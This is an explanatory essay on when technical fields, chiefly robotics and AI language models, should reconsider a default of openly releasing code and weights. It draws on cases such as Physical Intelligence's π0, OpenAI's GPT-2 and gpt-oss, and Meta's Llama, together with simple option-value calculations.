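# When a field should reconsider releasing its work openly

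## What is a default of open release?

Open release means making a paper, code, a design or a trained model available for anyone to copy, use and change. Some technical fields have a default of open release, which means that people release their work this way out of habit unless someone gives a reason not to. This default tends to take hold while a technology is young and weak and earns little.

Robotics has such a default today. In July 2026 a team at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, described a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The team had trained it on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers. The abstract of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) states that "Code and model checkpoints will be released." A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how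 the model behaves. The abstract gives no reason for the release, and readers in the field would hardly expect one. Groups that do give a reason keep it short. The company Robbyant, in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), offers its code, base model and benchmark data "to advance the field of robot learning", and the start-up Physical Intelligence presents the release of its robot model π0 as a contribution to a shared effort.

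Little in the robotics profession encourages researchers to question open release. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that roboticists have no incentive to assess risk before they upload software or present at a conference, and that most engineering degrees hardly cover the subject.

Open release is not universal, though. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists widely used models and marks whether the public can obtain a working implementation. Only four of the 13 models it classes as embodied (trained on robot actions, or producing them) are public, and Google's Gemini Robotics is not one of them. The list leaves out OpenVLA and Octo, two open models that many groups build on, so it probably understates how common open release is. Still, some of the largest developers already depart from the default,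 which the field has never discussed as a rule.

### What a group can release, and to whom

The parts of a release can be published separately. In an unusually complete release, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, put out the weights of a robot model on 5 May 2026, together with more than 720 hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots. It also published a reference hardware setup specifying the arms, cameras and workspace. The training code and the rest of the training data followed on 28 May. Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026) observes that some teams in the field release weights, fewer release data, and almost none publish enough for others to study the work closely.

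*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works on robot models, found that only the first version of NVIDIA's GR00T model has a paper. NVIDIA released the next three versions as code and weights with release notes, so outsiders can run them but cannot check the data and evaluations to the usual standard.

What a recipient gets depends on what is released. A reader of a paper gets an idea but must still pay to rebuild the thing it describes. Someone who downloads weights gets the finished ability without paying for training. Someone who downloads a hardware design must still buy and assemble the parts. For this reason, Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) argues that publishing code is not the same as distributing robots, since nobody can download batteries, motors or a factory.

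Most developers who publish an AI model's weights keep the training code and data private. Such a model is usually called "open source", but the accurate term is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts release into seven levels. In the table below, an API is a channel through which other people's software sends requests to a model.

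| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one application or website |
| API access (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Build the model into other software |
| API access with fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Also train the hosted model further for a special purpose |
| Open weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download the model, run it anywhere and modify it |
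| Weights, data and code with use restrictions (BLOOM) | Also study and reuse the training process, within a licence |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use |

The step from the fourth row to the fifth matters most. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it keeps the model on its own servers: update the safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off a user, or shut the whole system down. Once the public has downloaded the model, the developer has none of these controls over the copies. Gated access, giving the full artefact only to vetted users or on stated conditions, only partly preserves this control. The public has no copy, but the recipients do, and the developer depends on their promises and on how well they guard the files.

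### Why release runs one way

Within about three weeks of the first release, people had downloaded Ai2's files more than 400,000 times. Downloads are not the same as users, but the figure suggests how widely the files had spread. If Ai2 found a serious fault, it could delete its own copies and ask hosting sites to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this would stop many casual users, but it would not remove copies on private disks or other sites. Ai2 also could not make anyone install a corrected version.

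Licences do not restore control either. The makers of the Robot Operating System, an open toolkit used in much of robotics, oppose its use in weapons. But in a statement in Robohub's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, they concede that their permissive licences make it difficult, if not impossible, to limit such use.

A closed artefact, by contrast, can be opened at any time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, call release "one-directional" for this reason, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". (Closed models can escape too, through theft or a leak, so keeping weights private preserves the choice only as long as the security holds.)

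It is tempting to conclude that a group in doubt should always wait. But waiting has a price, and a rough calculation shows how much turns on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that a release has probability $p$ of proving harmful, with net harm $N$, and that otherwise it yields a benefit $b$ per month. Suppose also that waiting $t$ months would settle which case holds. Waiting is then the better choice only if

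$$pN > (1-p)\,b\,t.$$

With a 1% chance of harm and a six-month wait, $N$ has to be almost 600 times the monthly benefit. A model that folds towels is unlikely to come near that figure, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen might easily exceed it. So irreversibility is a strong reason to check for harm before releasing a model, but a much weaker reason to keep it closed regardless of the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that opening the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power.

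### Dual use and marginal risk

A technology is dual use if people can use it for a beneficial purpose and also for serious harm. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful uses. Export-control officials still tend to use it for technologies with both civilian and military uses, but the broader sense also covers crime, terrorism and surveillance. For example, the same camera-based steering software can guide an inspection drone along a power line or an armed drone to a target.

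By that standard, much of engineering is dual use, so the label alone is little help in deciding what to release. Before releasing something, a group needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. If three packages as good as the camera-steering software are already online, releasing a fourth gives an attacker almost nothing. But if the best existing package takes an expert a month to set up and the new one can be running in an afternoon, the release adds a good deal of risk, even though no drone can do anything it could not do before.

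The idea is clear but hard to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the release, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on that baseline. Small additions can also accumulate over successive releases until the total looks unacceptable, even though each one looked acceptable.

### Maturity is three measures

"The technology has matured" can mean that it does more, that more people can use it, or that it makes money, and each of these needs to be measured separately.

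Capability is what the technology can do at its best. In robotics, it is uneven. Kadam and Parsa describe company models that tidy homes that were not in their training data. Ai2's new model succeeded 20.6% of the time on a household benchmark that Ai2 designed to be hard. That was still about double the score of π0.5, a leading model from Physical Intelligence.

Ease of reuse is how little skill, money and equipment a non-expert needs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates this from release, because a developer may make a model available to everyone while few can afford to run it. By its figures, running Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of a server. A small model that DeepSeek derived from its reasoning system is also open-weight, and it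 runs on a personal computer.

Robot models are relatively easy to reuse, but their capability lags behind. According to The Robot Report, Physical Intelligence's published code needs a little over 8 gigabytes of memory to run a model, 22.5 to adapt it by a light method and 70 to retrain it fully. Users then need the expertise to tune the model on data from their own robot and test it there. Kadam and Parsa mention a smaller model, VLA-Adapter, that trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. However, the best results for models of this kind come from simulation, which tests much less than real use does.

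Revenue is what developers earn from the technology, whereas investment is a bet on future revenue and can arrive very early. According to The Robot Report, investors in recent funding rounds are assuming that robot intelligence will carry over from one machine to another, which the industry has not yet proved. Revenue belongs in the count, though it is not a danger sign in itself, because it changes what a developer gives up by releasing its work, and therefore how far an outsider should trust the developer's reasons for closing.

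Righetti and Boulanin rank robotics projects by two of these considerations, the maturity of the technology and the expertise someone would need to use it to cause harm. A theoretical paper ranks low because turning it into a functioning machine takes so much work, and a finished software package ranks higher. A maturity score alone would miss the difference between a powerful model that needs $200,000 of chips and a weak one that runs on a laptop. The two pose different problems, and a field could easily have both in the same year.

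### Reviewing, changing and withdrawing

A trigger is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that starts a review of the default or changes it. Tse and colleagues use two related terms for AI models. A "red line" is an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. They argue that developers of open-weight models, who cannot add protections after release, should set their yellow lines lower than developers of closed models do.

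A robotics field might, for instance, agree to hold a review once an openly released model can complete a fixed list of tasks on a robot it has never trained on, without an engineer adjusting it. MolmoAct 2 would not trigger this review, because it works on only three kinds of robot setup without further training. Agreeing in advance matters because a team that has just finished an expensive model and faces a paper deadline is badly placed to decide what should count as alarming.

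Arguments about open release often confuse three separate decisions. Reviewing the default means asking whether the reasons for it still hold, and they may well. For example, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, recommends that officials monitor "leading indicators", including the abilities of the best closed models, which open models are likely to match within months or years. Changing the default means releasing future work under different terms, perhaps through gated access or after a test. Withdrawing means trying to take back what people already have, which mostly fails for the reasons above.

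Keeping these separate rules out some bad arguments. "It is already out there" is a good objection to withdrawing last year's model but has no bearing on whether to release next year's stronger one. The Hugging Face essay maintains that "default secrecy is the wrong starting point", which is an argument only against making secrecy the default. The essay accepts that export controls and rules on dual-use research apply to robotics, and nothing in it counts against a periodic review.

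The question is which changes in capability, ease of reuse or revenue should lead a field to review its default, and which, if any, should lead it to release less. Four fields have records long or detailed enough to learn from, and in each an open or contested norm came under pressure as the field grew. Developers of AI language models came to disagree about whether to publish weights at all. Cryptographers wanted to publish while governments tried to restrict them, but the controls loosened over time, so cryptography is a useful check on any assumption that fields become less open as they mature. Biologists, who had a strong tradition of open publication, had to decide what to do about particular experiments on dangerous pathogens. Programmers who wrote flight software for hobby drones saw soldiers put it into weapons. Because all four fields came under pressure, they cannot be used to estimate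 how often a field matures without it.

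## Why release early, low-revenue technology openly, and does the argument hold?

The usual argument for releasing a young technology openly has four premises:

1. Early versions are too weak to do much harm.
2. The developer loses little income by giving them away.
3. Shared work speeds up the whole field.
4. The field can close later, if the technology becomes dangerous or valuable.

If all four premises are true, a young field gains much from open release and risks very little. For many robot models, the argument's conclusion is probably right. But developers seldom defend all four premises, and the claim that early versions are harmless is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders will quickly improve them.

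### The release of π0

On 4 February 2025 Physical Intelligence published the code and weights of π0, along with versions it had tuned for a few common robot arms. It expected people to adapt the model to their own machines. In the company's own experiments, adapting it had taken between 1 and 20 hours of data per task. The company had built π0 for its own robots and warned that the model "may or may not work for you". It hoped the release would bring feedback, new uses and larger public datasets.

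In *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn*, a podcast interview from March 2025, Finn said people were sometimes shocked that Physical Intelligence also gave robot designs to hardware makers. She explained that the field was only beginning and that models would be far better within a few years. Working openly now would mean that sturdier robots and people with the right skills were ready for those models. She said openness also helped with hiring, because strong researchers want to share their ideas and get credit. She was not very worried about competitors and thought the bigger risk was that nobody would solve the problem at all.

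Her co-founder Karol Hausman gave another reason in late 2025, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. The company cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, so it releases models partly to let others test them. When the hosts asked what the company would sell, Hausman said it might supply models, sell whole robots or do something else, but that it was "a little too premature" to choose.

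These reasons support the premise that sharing speeds up the field. They also fit the premise about income, since a company with no product has no sales to lose. None of them concerns harm. That omission matters little for a model that needs hours of demonstrations before it can fold a towel, but the same reasons would apply equally well to a dangerous model.

The company has since become less open with its best work. Physical Intelligence lists several stronger models after π0, including π0.5 in April 2025 and π\*0.6 that November. π0.7 followed in April 2026 and, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), can carry out tasks that were never in its training data. But in June 2026 the newest open model in the company's public repository, *openpi*, was still π0.5. On 13 October the company began offering its latest models through an API. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier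 Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their data, the company tunes a model on its own computers, and the customer's robot queries that model over a network.

Two weeks later Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors, at nearly double its previous valuation. Bloomberg's sources said it still had no revenue. So the company changed how it supplies its best models before it had any income. But the prospect of income had improved. A rival, Skild AI, had said in September that its sales were running at more than $100 million a year.

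### What openness costs a developer

Robotics is too young to provide good data on what a developer gives up by releasing a model, but language models provide better data. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for weights, licence, training data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running. They also counted how many developers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, built on each model every month.

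In their economic model, the owner of an AI model first decides how open to make it. Other developers then choose which model to build on, and the owner learns from their work and makes a better successor. An owner who chooses well will keep opening up until a little more openness costs as much as it returns:

$$\text{cost of a little more openness} = \text{short-run return} + \text{long-run return}.$$

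The cost of releasing a language model openly includes imitation by rivals. The short-run return is the value of the extra users the model attracts now, and the long-run return is the value of a better successor. Jamison and Yu estimate that short-run returns cover less than half of the cost. If so, a release pays off only if the owner gets enough back later. Among the four largest owners, they found a clear short-run return only for Alibaba's Qwen.

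The estimate depends on strong assumptions. Because nobody observes the cost of openness directly, Jamison and Yu had to infer it. They assumed a short-run value of 2.5 per user, worked out which costs would make the observed choices sensible, and then used those costs to estimate the returns. The resulting short-run value was only about 0.03 per user, and the calculation became unstable when they tried to reconcile the two values. Starting from 1 or 5 changed the estimated returns a great deal, though the long-run part still dominated. Since the method assumes that firms choose well, it counts whatever short-run revenue cannot explain as long-run return. That remainder could just as easily reflect Finn's hiring advantage, a sincere belief in open science, or error.

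The sample also limits the study. All 95 models have public weights, so the study compares degrees of openness, such as a permissive licence with a restrictive one. It does not compare releasing weights with keeping them private, which is the larger decision.

A more useful result for a maturing field concerns how many developers adopt a model. With quality $q$ on a scale from 0 to 1, Jamison and Yu estimate the effect of openness on adoption (in logarithms) as

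$$6.453 - 14.923\,q.$$

At the median quality in their sample, 0.169, the effect of openness is about 3.9. A model that scores 0.1 higher on openness would attract roughly 48% more developers, relative to the number who use none of these models. The effect falls to zero at a quality of 0.43. For the best model in the sample, at 0.575, it is about −2.1, and the same increase in openness would go with about 19% fewer developers. Jamison and Yu suggest that open weights are worth less to most people when a model is strong because it is too expensive to run themselves, but they do not claim to have shown this.

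A developer who followed these incentives would give weak models away and hold strong ones back. A cautious regulator might recommend much the same thing, but the agreement would be a coincidence, because Jamison and Yu's model includes only costs to the developer and leaves out harm to anyone else.

### Low revenue does not mean low danger

The revenue a developer gives up by releasing a technology openly is separate from the harm the technology may do to other people. Either can be low or high regardless of the other.

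| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Low revenue** | A towel-folding model with no customers. The developer tends to release it, and other people gain. | A free program that steers a small aircraft into a target. The developer tends to release it, and other people may pay heavily. |
| **High revenue** | A parcel-packing model that warehouses pay for. The developer tends to close it, and other people lose a harmless tool. | A paid model that finds and exploits software flaws. The developer tends to close it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the danger. |

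The early, low-revenue argument works for the towel-folding model but not for the free steering program, because poor sales don't limit the damage the program can do. Hobbyists' open flight software earned little compared with weapons contracts, but soldiers still used it in weapons. Low revenue may even increase the risk of misuse, since a project without income can rarely pay anyone to watch for it and has no large customers to ask awkward questions.

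When a technology is both lucrative and dangerous, outsiders have trouble telling why a developer withheld it. Google DeepMind, for instance, had both commercial and biosecurity reasons to hold back the code of AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structures, in 2024. The reason matters because a developer that withheld its technology for profit might release it if a rival started giving away something similar and openness became the better commercial strategy, even though the danger hadn't changed.

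Revenue is some evidence of how much harm a technology could do. A robot that works all day without supervision can make money, and some of the same abilities would make it useful to an attacker, so revenue and potential harm will often rise together. But Physical Intelligence's latest models became much more capable before the company had any revenue, and free tools may never bring in any. A field that waited for revenue before thinking about harm would overlook both cases.

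### What other people make of a release

π0 was weak when it came out, and its makers said so. But other people can change a model after its release by training it further, shrinking it or connecting it to other tools.

Other researchers have improved Physical Intelligence's models. *π_RL* (2025) took a version of π0 trained on only a small set of demonstrations and trained it further in simulation using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It reached 97.6% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, compared with 94.2% for a version of π0 trained on the full set of demonstrations. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a different reinforcement learning method and raised the success rate at passing a cube between two arms from 40% to 65%.

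Others have made the models easier to run. In December 2026, the company Multiverse Computing presented two models about 60% smaller than π0.5, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board*. They ran on a robot's onboard computer, where π0.5 ran out of memory under the same test settings, and they scored higher than π0.5 in simulated tasks. A robot that carries its own model needs no network connection, so nobody can stop it by cutting the connection.

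The tasks are harmless, and most of the results come from simulation. Still, outsiders made these models more capable and easier to reuse, and Physical Intelligence did not have to do anything for that to happen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI, told the US government that existing AI systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it warned that a model that looked harmless at release might not stay harmless, because new ways of prompting models, supporting them with other software or training them further had repeatedly added abilities that were hard to predict. Hausman described similar surprises with π0, telling Sequoia Capital that people had applied the company's open models to driving, surgical robots and agriculture, a wider range of uses than the company had imagined.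 He meant this as good news, and it probably is, but a developer that cannot foresee the good uses of its model is also unlikely to foresee all the harmful ones.

The premise about harm therefore has to hold for the most capable version that anyone is likely to build from the released model while it is still worth building on. That time limit reduces the worry considerably, because someone who wants a dangerous robot will start from the strongest open model they can find, and before long that will not be π0. The premise still looks safe for π0, because folding laundry is far from causing serious harm and the model will be obsolete before anyone closes that gap. The premise is less safe for a model that falls just short of a dangerous ability, since a few months of outside work might be enough to add it.

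### Does sharing speed up the field?

The same improvements are also some of the best evidence that sharing works, because outsiders made Physical Intelligence's models better at their own expense and published how they did it. Researchers also often use π0 and π0.5 as strong baselines in public papers, according to TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), an October 2026 article on a Chinese business site. For language models, Jamison and Yu estimate that when 100 more developers build on a model, the quality of its successor tends to be about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large gain, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of models and is weakly significant.

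The argument assumes that sharing speeds up the field and that the release is harmless, and these premises are in some tension. The better outsiders are at improving a release, the stronger the case that sharing speeds up the field, but the less sure the developer can be that the release is harmless. An advocate of open release can still hold both premises, but only if the model is so far from any serious danger that even rapid improvement would not bring it close.

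Developers can also do some of this learning without releasing weights. Physical Intelligence (2026) worked with Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry in San Francisco, and added Weave's data to the early training of its π0.6 model. Missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. A partner or an API customer sends data back as part of the arrangement, while someone who downloads weights has no obligation to the developer and may never contact it.

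A partnership cannot replace the freedom to look inside the model and change it, which the simulation experiments on π0 required. MIRI wants developers to keep dangerous future models closed, but it accepts that open access lets many more outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer. It counts this as an important reason for making current models more open.

Faster progress may also not be good, since a field that reaches useful abilities sooner will reach harmful ones sooner too. Finn would presumably answer that openness gives everyone more time to prepare, and that argument has some merit. But the value of that time depends on what people are preparing for. A laboratory that spends two years adapting π0 to new robots will learn a lot about using such models and perhaps nothing about preventing their misuse.

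### Can a field close later?

A single developer can stop releasing its work openly without much trouble. Physical Intelligence offered its newest models through an API and left its older ones openly available. Meta and Alibaba, which built much of their standing in AI on open-weight language models, have also held back some of their strongest models.

The developers in a field do not all change their release policies together. Three weeks before Physical Intelligence opened its API, Google's robotics unit Intrinsic made the opposite choice and open-sourced its infrastructure (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*). If one developer stops releasing weights, its users can move to another that still does.

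Closing also becomes harder the longer a field stays open. Reviewers get used to asking for code, start-ups build products on free weights, and chip makers and cloud companies plan on a supply of models that anyone can run. Finn's point about hiring adds another difficulty, because if the best researchers prefer open companies, the first company to close may lose some of them to its rivals. All these people can resist closing without being reckless, because each would now lose something from a change that would not have hurt them a few years earlier.

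David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

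The argument for releasing early, low-revenue technology openly depends on a judgement about harm made before anyone has had much chance to see any, and on the assumption that closing later will still be easy. The Collingridge dilemma is only a tendency, though. Governments have removed well-established technologies, such as leaded petrol, once they understood the damage, even if it took decades. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, which counts against open release because it is hard to undo.

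### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined whether to build on a natural area when nobody could restore it afterwards and better information about its worth was coming. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that waiting has value in such cases, which economists call option value, because the decision-maker can still act on what they learn. Someone who compares building now only with never building leaves out this value and will build too often.

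Open release has the same structure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model now brings a benefit of 10 but has a probability $p$ of later leading to serious harm of 200. The expected value of releasing now is $10 - 200p$.

The group could instead wait until it knows whether the harm would occur. If the model turns out to be safe, which has probability $1-p$, the group releases it late and gets 6, having lost 4 to the delay. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the group keeps it closed and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $6(1-p)$. The two choices are equal when

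$$10 - 200p = 6(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{4}{194} \approx 2.1\%.$$

| Chance of serious harm | Release now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 1% | 8 | 5.94 |
| 2% | 6 | 5.88 |
| 3% | 4 | 5.82 |
| 5% | 0 | 5.70 |

Between 2.1% and 5%, releasing the model does more good than harm on average, but waiting does better still. A group that asked only whether the model was worth releasing would wrongly decide to release it now.

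The break-even point would be about 29% if the harm were 20, and 0.2% if it were 2,000. It also matters what other developers do. If there were an even chance that someone else would release an equally good model anyway, the release would add only half as much harm on average, and the break-even point would rise to about 4.3%. (This leaves the benefit at 10, which is generous, since a rival's release would supply part of that as well.)

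The most serious objection to waiting is that people may learn nothing from it. A group that waits, learns nothing and then releases anyway gets $6 - 200p$, which is always 4 less than if it had released at the start. Hausman's remark about testing is relevant here, because a developer that finds out what its models can do mainly by releasing them will stay ignorant for longer if it keeps them private. Waiting makes sense only if the group uses the time to find out more, for example by testing the model itself or giving vetted outsiders access to it.

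Now suppose that the group could withdraw a release completely, recalling every copy at the first sign of trouble and before any harm occurred. If the model were safe, the group would get the full 10. If it were dangerous, the group would still keep the 4 it had gained before the recall. The expected value of releasing would then be

$$10(1-p) + 4p = 10 - 6p,$$

which is 4 more than the value of waiting, whatever $p$ is. There would be no reason to wait, even for a model that was quite likely to be dangerous. The case for waiting depends on the fact that nobody can take a release back.

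No real recall is perfect, and some harm may occur before it. If that early harm is $h$, releasing is still better as long as $p \times h$ is less than 4. Hosting a model comes fairly close to allowing a perfect recall, since the developer keeps control of it. Hosting has drawbacks. For example, some early customers of Physical Intelligence had trouble with their network connections. But a developer unsure about a model can host it and get much of the benefit while learning more about it.

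Lost revenue affects the developer's decision differently. Suppose the developer gains 3 from a release through recruits and feedback, loses $L$ in sales, and bears none of the harm to other people. It will release the model whenever $L$ is less than 3, regardless of $p$.

If the chance of harm is 4%, releasing the model is worth 2 to society as a whole and waiting is worth 5.76, but a developer with no sales to lose will release it anyway. If its potential sales later grow to 5, it will keep the model closed, although the expected harm from a release is 8 in both cases. Developers can also make the opposite mistake. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, releasing is worth 9.8 and waiting about 6, but a developer with sales of 5 at stake will keep the model closed.

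Most of the revenue a developer loses by releasing its work openly is not a loss to society, because users keep the money they would have paid. Society does lose if the developer can no longer afford to build the next model. That is a fair argument for letting companies close their work and charge for it, but it is unrelated to safety. The developer's choice would depend on $p$ only if someone made the developer bear part of the harm or took part in the decision.

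## What made AI language-model developers open or close their weights?

A developer might close its models' weights once it can sell access, regardless of harm to other people, or once the models become dangerous, even if nobody would pay for them. Language-model companies have opened and closed their weights often enough since 2019 to compare these two explanations. Stronger models are usually both easier to sell and easier to misuse, so the most useful cases are the few in which danger and sales would have led to different decisions.

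### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of coherent prose, but on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI, which had no product at the time and so no sales to protect, published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full weights, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam.

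OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It admitted it was unsure about the decision and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, releasing weaker versions first and watching for misuse before releasing stronger ones. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger models. OpenAI published the credibility scores with the final release.

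| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some users had discussed misusing GPT-2 but that nobody appeared to be doing it. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Governments and sophisticated criminals rarely plan in public, so the monitoring was reassuring mainly about amateurs.

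The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. Misuse was possible but apparently rare, and the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the next-largest version. Releasing it also added less risk than before, because others had reproduced GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken with more than five such groups by August. A student in Munich reproduced the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

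Many researchers doubted OpenAI's motives. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with critics accusing the company of seeking media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion divided over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. Publicity is useful to a young company, but OpenAI also spent months negotiating legal agreements with outside research groups and studying misuse, which is a lot of work for a stunt. GPT-2 is probably the best evidence that worry about harm alone can lead a developer to withhold a model, even though no one found as much misuse as OpenAI had feared.

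### GPT-3 becomes a product

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next and much stronger model, through an API instead of giving it the same staged release. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, according to *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020).

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could run such large models, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. The third reason rests on the value of keeping options open, so it did not depend on particular evidence that GPT-3 was dangerous, and OpenAI offered little such evidence.

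Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's concern about safety was sincere. The company reviewed each application before it could go live, limited access to approved customers and uses, and said it would cut off applications with weak protections. In doing so, it turned away possible revenue. Still, the business reason would have been enough on its own to keep GPT-3 closed, so it is impossible to tell from the decision how much the safety reason mattered.

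Better evidence for the value of control came later, when OpenAI (2024) reported in a submission to the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if it had released the models' weights.

According to the same submission, however, even OpenAI's most capable models were not rated as especially risky. One of the company's studies had found that GPT-4 did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological threat. OpenAI still kept GPT-4 closed, while openly releasing Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. If OpenAI had closed models only when its own tests found serious danger, it would have had little reason to treat GPT-4 differently. The example of the hackers partly justifies the decision, because catching ordinary misuse has some value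 even when catastrophe is unlikely.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could reason through hard problems at much lower cost than its American rivals. Soon afterwards a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

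OpenAI released two open-weight language models on 5 August 2025, its first since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, had 117 billion parameters and could run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. It came close to o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on reasoning tests. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the release would help small organisations and poorer countries, support research, and spread AI built in the United States.

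OpenAI also had fairly clear commercial reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release a strategic response to open-weight competitors. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5, which it kept closed, and the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that gpt-oss used only publicly known components, so rivals would learn little from it. An open model could also reach customers that OpenAI's hosted service could not. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks gave Fortune (2025) the example of a financial firm that wants to keep its customers' data on its own systems.

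Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model for misuse in biology and cyberattacks to test how dangerous it could be, and said the results had informed its decision. But gpt-oss was much more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had declined to release five years earlier, so a fixed level of danger doesn't explain both choices.

Lower marginal risk might explain why OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-3. By August 2025 anyone could download R1 or a strong model from Alibaba's Qwen team, so gpt-oss probably gave attackers fewer new capabilities than GPT-3 would have in 2020. But those Chinese models had also eroded OpenAI's commercial lead. Concern about either marginal risk or market share would have given a company more reason to open up in 2025, so the comparison can't separate the two motives.

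### Meta changes course

Meta launched its Llama family of models in February 2023. That July, it opened Llama 2 to both research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models would spread the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from holding all the power, and make deployment safer. He also said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to models. Openness had therefore not yet cost Meta much.

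Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe, though he named no threshold. According to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025), he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns.

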